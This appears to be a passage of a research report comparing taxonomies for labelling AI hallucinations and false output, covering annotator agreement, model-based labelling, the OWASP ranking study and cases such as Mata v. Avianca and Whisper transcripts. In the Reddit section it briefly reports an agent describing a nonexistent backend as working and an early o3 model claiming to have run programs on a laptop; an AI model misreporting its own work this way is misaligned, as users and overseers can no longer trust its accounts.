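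One of the 12 categories is "AI Hallucinations, Fabrications, and Inaccuracies". Its definition describes technical failures, so even this taxonomy of harms contains a category of failure modes. It has 94,005 entries.

| Subcategory | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 32,427 | 34% |
| Factual hallucinations and confabulations | 28,238 | 30% |
| Faulty computer code | 23,689 | 25% |
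| Wrong calculations | 9,124 | 10% |
| No subcategory | 527 | 1% |

A post could have several labels, but these rows add up to the total, so the total seems to count labels. The number of separate posts is probably lower.

About 70% of the entries fall outside factual hallucinations, the only subcategory that clearly fits Li and colleagues' definition of hallucination. Users complain about code that doesn't run, incorrect arithmetic and requests that the model ignores. Xu and colleagues also count ignored instructions as hallucination, but most expert lists used for incidents and risks do not. The grouping makes some sense for users, who have to check or redo the work after any of these faults, but it is too broad for developers, because a wrong date and an ignored word limit need different fixes.

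Reddit users wrote the complaints, but Gemini grouped them and named the group, so the name doesn't show that users call all these faults hallucination. The taxonomy is also inconsistent in its use of the term, because it defines ignored instructions as different from hallucinations. When Rowe and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the MIT repository's, they matched factual hallucinations to subdomain 3.1, on false or misleading information, and the whole category to 7.3, on lack of capability or robustness. This division is sensible and suggests that "inaccuracies and failures" would have been a better name for the category.

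Rowe and colleagues discuss some false statements under headings other than hallucination. One user reported that an agent kept describing a system as connected and working when its backend had never existed. They discuss this case under errors in using tools, in a category for autonomous agents. The early version of o3 made the same kind of false report when it said it had run programs on a laptop. A search for hallucinations would miss the user's case, even though the user's main problem was that the agent's account was untrue.

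The Reddit data also provide a rough check on the incident databases. Malicious use was more than three times as common as hallucination in the 499 incidents, but on Reddit, factual hallucinations received nearly twice as many labels as deepfakes and other abusive synthetic media (14,929). The two datasets count different things, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Still, the reversal is consistent with newspapers reporting striking abuses and users complaining about everyday errors.

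### The argument that only the reader decides

The failure labels described so far may not help anyone foresee harm. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) argue that taxonomies of hallucination classify text by comparing it with a reference, such as a source document or the facts. Whether the text does harm depends on how a reader responds to it. They compare a hedged falsehood that a user notices and discounts with a confident one that a user acts on. Both can have the same label, but only the second is likely to hurt anyone.

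Readers do not always know to be cautious. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucinations in a journal on misinformation, points out that people may assume AI-generated content works like a traditional information source. Marta might have doubted a stranger's guess about the deadline but trusted the chatbot because it sounded like the town's website.

Müller and colleagues therefore propose asking users to judge the output. After working with a chatbot, users rate ten statements, half positive and half negative, on a five-point scale, which gives a score from −1 to +1. In one study, 193 participants wrote their own prompts in sessions meant to provoke hallucinations. The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether the sources could be verified, and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. Participants were more critical of how the chatbots presented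 and sourced their answers than of the facts.

The scale measures how reliable the output seemed. Müller and colleagues did not check whether any answer was true, and they say they have not compared the scores with an objective measure. This seriously limits the scale's use for foreseeing harm, because the readers most at risk are those who believe a false answer. Marta would probably have given the chatbot a high score if she had filled in the form just after reading "30 June", while a suspicious reader would have given it a low score and rung the town hall.

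The scale therefore cannot replace checking the text, but the argument behind it could still be right. Suppose 1,000 people receive the paracetamol sentence and 100 take the dose. If the chatbot adds "Check this with a pharmacist", perhaps only ten do. The sentence about eight grams is equally false either way, so a taxonomy that records only its falsehood would miss a tenfold difference in how many people are at risk.

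But the added warning is also part of the text, as is how confidently the answer is stated. Taxonomies can record such features, and NIST already limits confabulation to content that a model states confidently. The subject of the answer is informative too. A developer who finds two false answers in a test, one about the number of steps in a lighthouse and one about a dose of paracetamol, can tell without surveying readers that the dose should be fixed first. Labels on the text can help developers predict which errors are most likely to hurt someone, although they cannot determine whether a particular person will come to harm.

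Developers also have to label errors before anyone acts on them. If they waited to see how readers responded, Ruth's liver damage might be the first evidence that the dose was dangerous. They can label the error, its subject and its tone before release, and add what readers believed and did later. If an agent submits Marta's form itself, there may be no reader, and the output is all anyone can check in time.

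## How consistently people and models apply the categories

A label is useful to a developer or regulator only if other people would have chosen it too. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a local builder, and one annotator files the case under defamation while another files it under misinformation. The number of defamation cases in the database then depends on who did the labelling. Researchers test for this by having several people or models label the same items independently.

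### Measuring agreement

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each sort ten false chatbot answers into "misinformation" and "defamation".

| | Ben: misinformation | Ben: defamation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: misinformation** | 6 | 1 |
| **Ana: defamation** | 1 | 2 |

They chose the same label for eight of the ten answers, so their raw agreement is 80%. Some of that could be luck. Each of them used "misinformation" seven times and "defamation" three times. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most they could have gained over it:

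κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Now suppose that Ana and Ben agree on eight cases of misinformation, and that each calls a different one of the other two answers defamation. Raw agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to −0.11 because they never agreed on a case of defamation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes the same effect in four studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In all four, raw agreement was above 85% but the chance-corrected figure was below 0.45. False output is often a rare category in incident records, so raw agreement can make the labelling look better than it is.

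Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the first example, Ana and Ben disagreed on 20% of the answers. Of their 20 labels, 14 were misinformation and six were defamation, so two drawn at random would differ about 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.44, or about 0.55. By Krippendorff's convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and a value between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

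If annotators can give an item several labels, researchers often measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both chose by the number that either chose. The index does not correct for agreement by chance. Suppose Ana labels Ruth's paracetamol case as bodily injury, financial loss and information degradation, and Ben chooses only the first two. Their index is 2/3, or about 0.67.

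A high percentage agreement can hide frequent disagreement. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), three coders labelled how people and organisations had tried to repair the harm in 200 AIAAIC incidents. They reached 93% agreement on the type of action, and GPT-4 Turbo matched their labels 87% of the time. The 93% is less impressive than it sounds because the sample covered ten types of action. If two coders each ticked one type and always chose different ones, they would still agree about the eight that neither had ticked, which is 80%.

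### Tests with human annotators

AIAAIC volunteers tested their taxonomy in nine rounds between February and April 2024 and made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues built a tool for this that shows annotators the definitions, draws a diagram of everyone's answers and computes Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for each incident. It helped them find definitions that people read differently. They expect the average alpha to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves but never to reach it, because volunteers vary and new uses of AI keep appearing.

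Their paper gives no value for alpha, however, so readers cannot tell how well the volunteers agreed on "information degradation" or any other entry. The volunteers also belonged to the group that wrote the definitions, and people who have discussed a definition for months know its intended meaning better than someone who has only read it. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested the taxonomy on outsiders.

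Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced but did not eliminate the variation between CSET's annotators. CSET added questions about the conditions in which a harm occurred, so that everyone would look at the same details. This helped, but annotators still brought their own cultural and personal experience to each case.

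Two other studies publish agreement figures. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, with fields for the system, the attack and the resulting harm. They tried it on 16 incidents and reworded parts of it, and then three of them tagged five more incidents. Their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of the three had much less background than the third. The sample is very small, and annotators who had not helped to design the taxonomy would probably agree less.

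A larger study, by Jiao and colleagues, covers 1,331 incidents involving children. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before settling their differences by discussion. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking incidents coded by their plausible worst case. By Krippendorff's convention, the harm categories support tentative conclusions and the failure modes barely do. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

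These averages are weak evidence of agreement about false output. Hallucination or fabrication was the primary failure in 47 of the 1,331 incidents, so a random sample of 150 would contain about five. Misinformation was the harm to an individual child in six incidents (fewer than one expected in the sample) and the harm to society in 24 (about three expected). The coders could have disagreed about all of these cases without changing alpha much.

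Agreement can be much higher. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures in the measurement of AI systems into six classes. A senior machine-learning engineer at Meta, given only the class definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, chose the same class as the taxonomy's author for all 20, including four the engineer considered ambiguous. But both annotators were specialists, and 20 incidents are too few to rule out occasional disagreement. Two people who disagree on 14% of cases in the long run would still agree on 20 in a row about one time in twenty.

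### Models as annotators

Models can label thousands of incidents, more than people have time to read. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with human raters on two narrow questions: whether an incident involved injury or damage by a self-driving vehicle, and whether it involved a chatbot that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

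| Average kappa | Between humans | Between the model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with the humans at least as well as they agreed with one another, except on one part of the vehicle question. In deciding whether the harmful event had occurred, its kappa with the humans was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between humans. Only three people rated the vehicle incidents and four the chatbot incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that one perfect score came from a rater who had seen the model's labels. Even with a precisely worded question, people fell well short of perfect agreement with one another.

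Bieringer and colleagues were less satisfied with ChatGPT, whose agreement with their human coders was only around 0.55. They recommend using language models to support human annotators, not replace them. Their taxonomy requires open descriptions of a system and an attack, which are harder to produce than answers to a narrow question, and newer models would probably do better.

A common safeguard is to have a model classify the same item several times. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* had a model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes random errors but not a consistent misunderstanding of a category. If a model takes "misinformation" to include every edited photograph, it will probably make the same mistake all three times.

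### The OWASP study: second by incidents, thirteenth by vote

The largest test of a category for false output comes from two leading members of the OWASP project that ranks risks for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared an expert vote with incident records. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks by importance. For the other side of the comparison, Lambros and Wilson did the following:

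1. They collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 received a usable label. Of these, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from the AIAAIC repository.
2. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every incident to one of the 20 entries or marked it as out of scope, and the majority decided.
3. A statistical model adjusted the count for each entry to allow for labelling errors, and ranked the entries by the result.

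Misinformation ranked second by incidents, with a 90% interval from first to fifth place. The experts had ranked it thirteenth, with an interval from ninth to sixteenth. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, came first in the experts' ranking and twelfth by incidents.

Lambros and Wilson compared the experts' ranking of risks with the ranking from incident records using a weighted kappa, which penalises small differences in rank less than large ones. The kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57 that includes zero, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. It does not measure whether annotators chose the same labels. The experts judged how important each risk was, while the records reflect how often each risk reached a public database, so the rankings could differ widely even if every label were correct. Lambros and Wilson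 suggest that the experts may have ranked misinformation low because many of the incidents describe harm done with AI rather than a weakness inside a language model. In the final ranking, the experts' vote counted three times as much as the incidents, which kept misinformation in the lower half.

The high incident rank is also much less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. It depends on precision, the share of incidents filed under an entry that belong there. Lambros and Wilson estimated precision for each entry using 323 labels they checked by hand and a larger set of reviewed incidents. The estimates ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search. But all 323 checks were on the vulnerability records, and the evidence for misinformation comes largely from the AIAAIC records, where nobody had measured precision. For those, the statistical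 model initially treated any precision between 0% and 100% as equally likely. If the models had filed 100 AIAAIC incidents under misinformation, there would be no way to tell from the data whether 90 or 13 of them belonged there.

Overlapping categories make the count less certain still. Consider a deepfake video that spreads a false story about a politician. It fits three of the 20 entries:

- misinformation, because the content is false;
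- weaponized abuse, because someone used AI to attack the politician;
- cross-modal safety bypass, because the attack works through video.

Each model had to pick one entry. None of the three is exactly wrong, but the incident counts only toward the one the models pick. Lambros and Wilson attribute a large part of the misinformation count to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, so misinformation's second place is poor evidence about chatbots that give wrong answers to honest questions like Marta's.

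The answer key came from one reviewer, who labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone and then again after seeing the models' votes. The first label differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, and the final label differed in 553 cases, or 46%. If the 75% covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' consensus in at least about 350 cases. The votes may have helped the reviewer notice something they had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to the models. There is no way to tell which without a second reviewer, and Lambros and Wilson call this the study's central limitation.

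About 38% of the reviewed incidents belonged to none of the 20 entries. Lambros and Wilson give inconsistent accounts of how the models handled such incidents. In one place they report that the models' consensus put 2,394 incidents out of scope, and in another that the classifier behind the ranking never used the out-of-scope option and filed too many incidents under misinformation and two other crowded entries. They find that the ranking of the entries still closely matches the answer key, with a rank correlation of 0.918. A ranking can be accurate despite many wrong labels if the errors do not change the order, so the correlation doesn't show that individual labels are reliable. When Lambros and Wilson ran the classification on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had already labelled, it reproduced only 26% of the labels.

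### One report, nineteen explanations

The OECD's incident monitor also uses language models to label events, and it publishes a reason for each article's label. Readers can therefore compare how the models labelled the same facts in different newspapers. In September 2025, 19 articles covered NewsGuard's report on how often leading chatbots repeat false claims. The monitor labelled 18 of them as an incident and one as a hazard.

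| Outlet | Main reason given | Label |
|---|---|---|
| elsalvador.com | Misinformation may become normal, but the article documents no concrete harm | Hazard |
| Gestión | The chatbots are spreading falsehoods and could influence public opinion | Incident |
| Youm7 | Misinformation "can harm communities by misleading the public" | Incident |
| 24horas.cl | The harm is under way, and falsehoods can undermine trust and democracy | Incident |
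| Página/12 | The chatbots harm communities and violate rights | Incident |

The reason given for labelling the Youm7 article an "incident" describes what misinformation can do, which is how the OECD defines a hazard. The reason for the Página/12 article also cites a violation of rights but doesn't name the right. 24horas.cl and Noticias SIN ran articles with the same headline, but only the reason for the 24horas.cl article mentions democracy. The Salvadoran headline refers to a growing "risk" of misinformation, and the software may have followed that wording. If so, a journalist's choice of words decided the label, since the underlying test was the same.

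The single hazard label is arguably correct, because only NewsGuard's testers saw the false answers, but a vote among the 19 explanations would have rejected it 18 to 1. High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when every label comes from the same kind of software, which is also a reason to be cautious about the three-model vote in the OWASP study.

The monitor can also count the same event more than once. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it processes news in a moving four-day window, so a related article that appears later may become a separate entry. A later article about the NewsGuard report could have its own label.

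### Which disagreements better instructions can cure

Vague definitions are the easiest cause of disagreement to remove. One extra rule, such as "if only testers saw the false answers, label the event a hazard", would settle how to label all 19 articles about the NewsGuard report. Both people and models could apply it, provided that the model's prompt includes it. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, wrote rules and worked examples for a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents, but did not include the rules in the prompt for the model that classified the incidents. One rule also puts a regulator's fine under legal enforcement, while a worked example of a $10 million fine adds a second label for financial remedies. Annotators given both could reasonably disagree, so instructions need testing as much as definitions do.

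Overlapping categories are harder to apply consistently. Jiao and colleagues found the lowest agreement where the boundary between labels is disputed, as with "improper use" and "malicious use". A rule can force a choice. For example, when pupils in Spain made fake nude images of classmates, Jiao and colleagues classified the harm under dignity rather than psychological harm, because it lay in how others saw the girls. A similar rule could assign every political deepfake to "weaponized abuse". Annotators would then agree, but anyone counting false content would miss those cases. For the deepfake, it would be better to change the form to let annotators record all three labels.

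Better instructions for annotators cannot supply facts missing from an incident report. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents involving children, the sources gave too little detail for the coders to assign a harm to an individual child. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to the public from information that nobody can obtain, such as deleted logs or what would have happened without the AI system. A newspaper report of Marta's lost rebate might not mention whether she would otherwise have rung the town hall, and she might not know herself. Instructing annotators to write "unknown" instead of guessing would make their labels more consistent, but it would not show what caused her loss. Better incident reports could fill some of these gaps, but not all.

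Annotators' backgrounds can differ in expertise or in values, and the two need different responses. Bieringer and colleagues' disagreements about harm came partly from a lack of expertise, which guidelines and training can reduce. Annotators may also disagree because their values differ. If a chatbot falsely says that a shopkeeper has left his religion, an annotator from a country where such a rumour can get someone killed may record a threat to his physical safety, while another sees a minor factual error. More detail about where the shopkeeper lives might help them agree. If it doesn't, the database could keep both labels and the annotators' reasons instead of a single consensus label, which would hide the dispute from later users.

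## Translating between taxonomies, with three worked cases

Even when annotators agree under one taxonomy, their records may be impossible to convert into another. A researcher who wants to combine the AI Incident Database with Li and colleagues' 499 incidents, for example, has to decide which labels correspond. Three documented cases show the difficulty: invented court citations, a false accusation against a named man, and transcripts containing words that nobody said.

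### Invented citations in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the suit because the time limit for suing had passed. According to CBS News' *A lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing*, Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, responded with a brief he had researched with ChatGPT. A New York Times account on the website of Washington Courts reports that Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions cited in the brief, the judge ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers submitted a collection of cases that did not exist.

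News reports at the time counted six invented cases. Charlotin's database of such filings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten, along with one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions, and gives the fine as $5,000. The same brief could therefore add one to a total of incidents, six or ten to a total of invented cases, or 18 to a total of all defects.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 541* treats the case as one incident and dates it to 4 May 2023, when the judge issued an order about the citations, although the database's guide recommends using the day of the filing. It lists Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and Mata as the people harmed, but not Avianca, whose lawyers had to search for cases that did not exist. The OECD monitor's entry on a similar Canadian case, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Cases in B.C. Court* (2024), does count this kind of harm,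 mentioning extra work and costs for the opposing lawyers.

Some of the labels for Mata follow directly from the schemes. Li and colleagues classify invented court citations as hallucination plus improper use, and the harm as erosion of due process. NIST's account of confabulation mentions invented citations. The AI Incident Database's software assigned the case to MIT subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information". The fine is a financial loss under both the AIAAIC and CSET schemes, and CSET notes that misinformation can lead to legal action that ends in fines.

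Other labels require judgement. CSET's "detrimental content" includes misinformation, but its annotators would have to decide whether that word fits a brief that only a judge and a few lawyers were meant to read. Under the AIAAIC scheme, an annotator could add a potential harm to human rights, because the invented precedents might have led to an unfair decision against Avianca if nobody had checked them. The OECD monitor's entry *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) uses similar reasoning to classify the event as a breach of rights or legal obligations, partly because it "could lead to unjust outcomes".

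### A false accusation in Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement (Tedone, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, 2026). The output described him as a treasurer and chief financial officer who had misappropriated funds (Mind Matters, *Case Study*, 2025).

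Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia court in June 2023 (Lambert, *Defamation in the AI Age*). The claim failed in May 2025 (Humanoid Liability, *AI Defamation & Hallucination Liability*, an online legal guide). The court rejected it partly because Riehl had not believed the accusation and Walters had shown no damages.

Those two findings affect the harm label but not the output label. The summary was a confabulation in NIST's sense and a hallucination in Li and colleagues' sense, whether or not anyone believed it. The AIAAIC definition of defamation requires a false perception of the person, so if the only reader did not believe the story, the harm was at most potential. Li and colleagues have an entry for "defamation/libel/slander", and their rule of assuming the worst when reports are unclear would have favoured that label before the ruling. Once it was known that the reader had not believed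 the story, a careful annotator could object that there was no harm to record.

The version of CSET's scheme for the AI Incident Database has no category for reputational harm, so the closest label is "detrimental content". CSET mentions that other users of the framework could add such a category.

The best guide to the MIT label is how the AI Incident Database classified similar cases. Its software chose subdomain 3.1 for *Incident 998*, in which ChatGPT falsely accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, of killing his sons. It also chose the misinformation domain for the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT falsely said had been imprisoned for bribery. Subdomain 3.1 is therefore the obvious choice for Walters.

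The OECD's monitor went further with Holmen and recorded a harm that had already occurred. One explanation in the OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) is that he had taken legal action for defamation. Legal action is a poor test of whether harm occurred, since Walters also took it and could not show any damages. In any case, according to the AI Incident Database, Holmen filed his complaint under European data-protection law.

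### Words that nobody said

Whisper is OpenAI's speech-to-text system. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues compared its transcripts with recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these passages harmful because they added violence, invented associations or implied a false authority.

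In one example from Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker describes a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript adds that "he killed a number of people". ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* reports that in another recording, a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they were Black.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 732* summarises the study as finding that 1% of 13,000 clips contained *harmful* hallucinations. In the study, 1% was the rate for hallucinations of any kind, and 38% of those were harmful. If each affected clip contained one hallucination, 130 clips were affected and about 50 of them contained a harmful one, so the summary makes harmful hallucinations look more than two and a half times as common as they were.

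"Harmful" here describes the invented words rather than their consequences. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, explain that nearly 40% of the inventions were harmful or concerning because they could misrepresent the speaker. Schellmann also worked on the study, so the article is not independent confirmation. The study didn't follow anyone who lost a job or received the wrong treatment because of a transcript, so most schemes would classify the harms as potential.

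The MIT labels for Whisper vary most. The software classified the study under 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups", presumably because people with speech impairments were more exposed to the errors. It put a separate entry on Whisper's use in hospitals, AI Incident Database's *Incident 827*, under 3.1. A Japanese copy of that entry, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 827*, has a second machine classification under 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", with overreliance (5.1) and toxic content (1.2) as secondary labels.

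In 2026 Ontario's auditor general reported that most of the AI transcription tools approved for doctors there had produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes (OECD, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations*, 2026). Incompleteness is a different defect from fabrication, because a note can leave out an allergy without adding anything that nobody said.

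### The labels side by side

Labels in plain type follow from a scheme's definitions or appear in a published record. Labels in italics are judgements that another careful annotator could disagree with.

| Scheme | Mata: invented citations | Walters: false accusation | Whisper: invented speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC | Financial loss (actual); *human rights harm (potential)* | *Defamation (potential)* | *Defamation or bodily injury (potential), depending on the words* |
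| CSET, database version | Financial loss (tangible harm event); *detrimental content* | *Detrimental content* | *Detrimental content; differential treatment* |
| MIT | 3.1 False or misleading information | *3.1 False or misleading information* | 1.3 for the study; 3.1 and later 7.3 for hospitals |
| NIST | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Li and colleagues, failure | Hallucination and improper use | Hallucination | *Hallucination* |
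| Li and colleagues, harm | Erosion of due process | *Defamation* | *Toxic content, stereotyping or unfair capability distribution* |

The NIST row is the most consistent because NIST labels the output, and all three outputs contain confidently stated inventions. But someone who sees only the label "confabulation" cannot tell whether a lawyer was fined or a radio host was slandered.

Whisper's hallucination label is in italics because Li and colleagues define hallucination as making false claims "as if they were facts", and the transcript doesn't directly claim that the boy killed anyone. It does falsely imply that the speaker said so, which seems enough to justify the label.

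### Where the labels fail to match

A researcher converting a list of incidents from MIT subdomain 3.1 to Li and colleagues' harms has to go back to the news reports, because incidents in the same subdomain can map to different harms. Mata becomes erosion of due process, for example, while Walters becomes defamation. Converting in the other direction loses this distinction, because both harms become 3.1.

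A converter may also match a failure to a harm because their names seem related. For example, a program that converted everything Li and colleagues class as hallucination to misinformation would classify Mata as misinformation, although the main harm in that case was to the legal process.

Some categories in one taxonomy have no counterpart in another. CSET's database version has no category for the harm to Walters' reputation. The MIT domains sort risks and have no category for physical, financial or property harm, so they leave out the fine in Mata. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a system for classifying the database's records that addresses this second gap with a separate scale for the severity of harm.

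The same word can have different meanings. Both the AIAAIC scheme and Li and colleagues' taxonomy list "defamation" as a harm, but Li and colleagues also use the word in their definition of malicious use, for cases where a person uses AI to defame someone. Riehl did not do that. A court uses the word in another sense and may consider fault and damages, so a defamation label in a database does not establish that anyone broke the law.

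### How many cases of misinformation?

These mismatches can change a count dramatically. Suppose a small database holds ten incidents:

- four court filings with invented cases;
- two false accusations, each with one reader who did not believe it;
- two hospital transcripts with invented words;
- one false historical claim that a chatbot made and thousands of people came to believe;
- one deepfake video that a campaigner made to mislead voters, and that succeeded.

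The table counts each incident once per scheme, using the incident's main harm for Li and colleagues' scheme. The CSET counts are based on the assumption that CSET's annotators treat every false output as detrimental content.

| Nearest category to "misinformation" | Filings | Accusations | Transcripts | History | Deepfake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET: detrimental content | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **10** |
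| MIT domain 3, with transcripts under 3.1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | **9** |
| MIT domain 3, with transcripts under 7.3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **7** |
| AIAAIC: actual information degradation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Li and colleagues: misinformation as main harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

The total ranges from one to ten, although everyone agrees on what happened. The two MIT rows differ only because entries were reclassified in the same way as Whisper's hospital entry. A newspaper comparing last year's nine with this year's seven might report that misinformation had fallen, when the software caused the entire drop.

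Real totals also depend on how "misinformation" is defined. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 109 incidents under misinformation, or 11% of the 988 that the software had classified. Another 84 are under subdomain 4.1, which covers both disinformation and surveillance. Someone who used "misinformation" for both honest errors and deliberate campaigns might add the two and get 193, or almost 20%. That could be too high, because some of the 84 may concern surveillance, and the label doesn't show how many do.

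### Crosswalks and shared vocabularies

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. A useful one also states the relation between them, since "hallucination = misinformation" would reproduce the errors above. SKOS, a web standard for publishing category lists, has codes for exact, broader, narrower and related matches. A short crosswalk for the three cases might include these rows:

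| From | To | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of due process (Li and colleagues) | Harm to civil liberties, rights or democratic norms (CSET) | Narrower |
| Hallucination (Li and colleagues) | Confabulation (NIST) | Partial overlap: NIST adds departures from the input but requires a confident tone |
| False or misleading information (MIT 3.1) | Misinformation (Li and colleagues) | Partial overlap: 3.1 also takes in false accusations and court filings |
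| Defamation (AIAAIC) | CSET's database version | No counterpart |

In the first row, every case of eroded due process is a harm to rights, so software can convert that label automatically. It can't do the reverse, because not every harm to rights is a case of eroded due process. For partial overlaps, a person or a capable model has to reread the incident reports, and a crosswalk can only identify which records need rereading.

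The MIT AI Risk Repository already connects taxonomies on a large scale by sorting their categories into its own. Its December 2025 update added nine frameworks, including the failure taxonomy of Li and colleagues. This sorting helps readers find related categories, but it also lists failure modes as risks, so a reader who wants to know what Li and colleagues meant by one of them should check the original.

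CSET designed its framework with conversion in mind. It expects users to write their own versions and argues that these can be mapped to one another if users document which parts of the common core they kept, dropped or redefined. This should work well for the harm to Walters' reputation, for instance, because the documentation would at least show if a category was missing. It does not help with taxonomies that don't share the core.

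Publishing categories in a form software can read makes crosswalks easier to maintain. AVID's *Taxonomy Library*, part of a database of AI vulnerabilities, shares its taxonomies in MISP, a standard format for exchanging information about security threats. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for a machine-readable format and a unique identifier for each category, and says new taxonomies should ideally be mappable to the major existing ones. Unique identifiers would prevent confusion like that over the two MIT codes for fraud.

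An identifier should also include the version. The revised Whisper entry records which version of the instructions the classifier used, that this was its second classification, and that no person had corrected it. Anyone who noticed a sudden fall in the number of entries under subdomain 3.1 could use these details to check whether fewer such incidents had occurred or the classification software had changed.

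As another improvement, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) proposes that models score the relevance of every category. In the pilot study it describes, models had to choose one category per taxonomy for each incident. With scoring, a model might give the hospital transcripts 0.9 for lack of robustness and 0.7 for false information, which would preserve both readings. But anyone who wanted a count would still have to choose a cut-off, and the transcripts would count as false information at 0.6 but not at 0.8.

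### The OECD's common reporting framework

To standardise incident reports, the OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident and its context. Countries can use the same criteria while following their own laws on how to respond to an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD intends the framework as a global benchmark across jurisdictions and sectors.

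Common criteria make it easier to compare a report on a court filing in New York with a report on one in Vancouver, even if the two countries classify them differently. But the framework uses the OECD's existing definition of an incident, so Walters' case would qualify only if the false accusation violated his rights or led to another harm the definition lists. If Riehl had told nobody about the accusation, there would probably have been no report.

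Sidhu and colleagues also describe a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory reporting, which builds on the OECD definition. Reports would have to include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, people and organisations affected, and context. Unlike the OECD's definition, the proposal counts near misses as incidents, which would help keep a record of cases such as an invented citation that a clerk notices before a judge relies on it.

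### A record with separate fields

The most reliable way to avoid translation errors is to record the facts from which each scheme derives its label. For false output, that means separate fields for the defect in the output, the failures behind it, each harm and the person who suffered it. Charlotin already separates the nature of the invented material from the court's sanction and the size of the fine. A fuller record for Mata could look like this:

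| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Defect in the output** | Fabrication (ten invented cases); also one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions |
| **Model failure** | Hallucination |
| **Human failure** | Improper use: Schwartz did not verify the cases before filing them |
| **Harm 1** | Actual financial loss of $5,000; harmed: the lawyers and their firm |
| **Harm 2** | Actual extra work; harmed: Avianca's lawyers |
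| **Harm 3** | Potential damage to his lawsuit; harmed: Roberto Mata |
| **Harm 4** | Potential loss of a fair decision; harmed: Avianca |
| **Evidence** | Court records and news reports |
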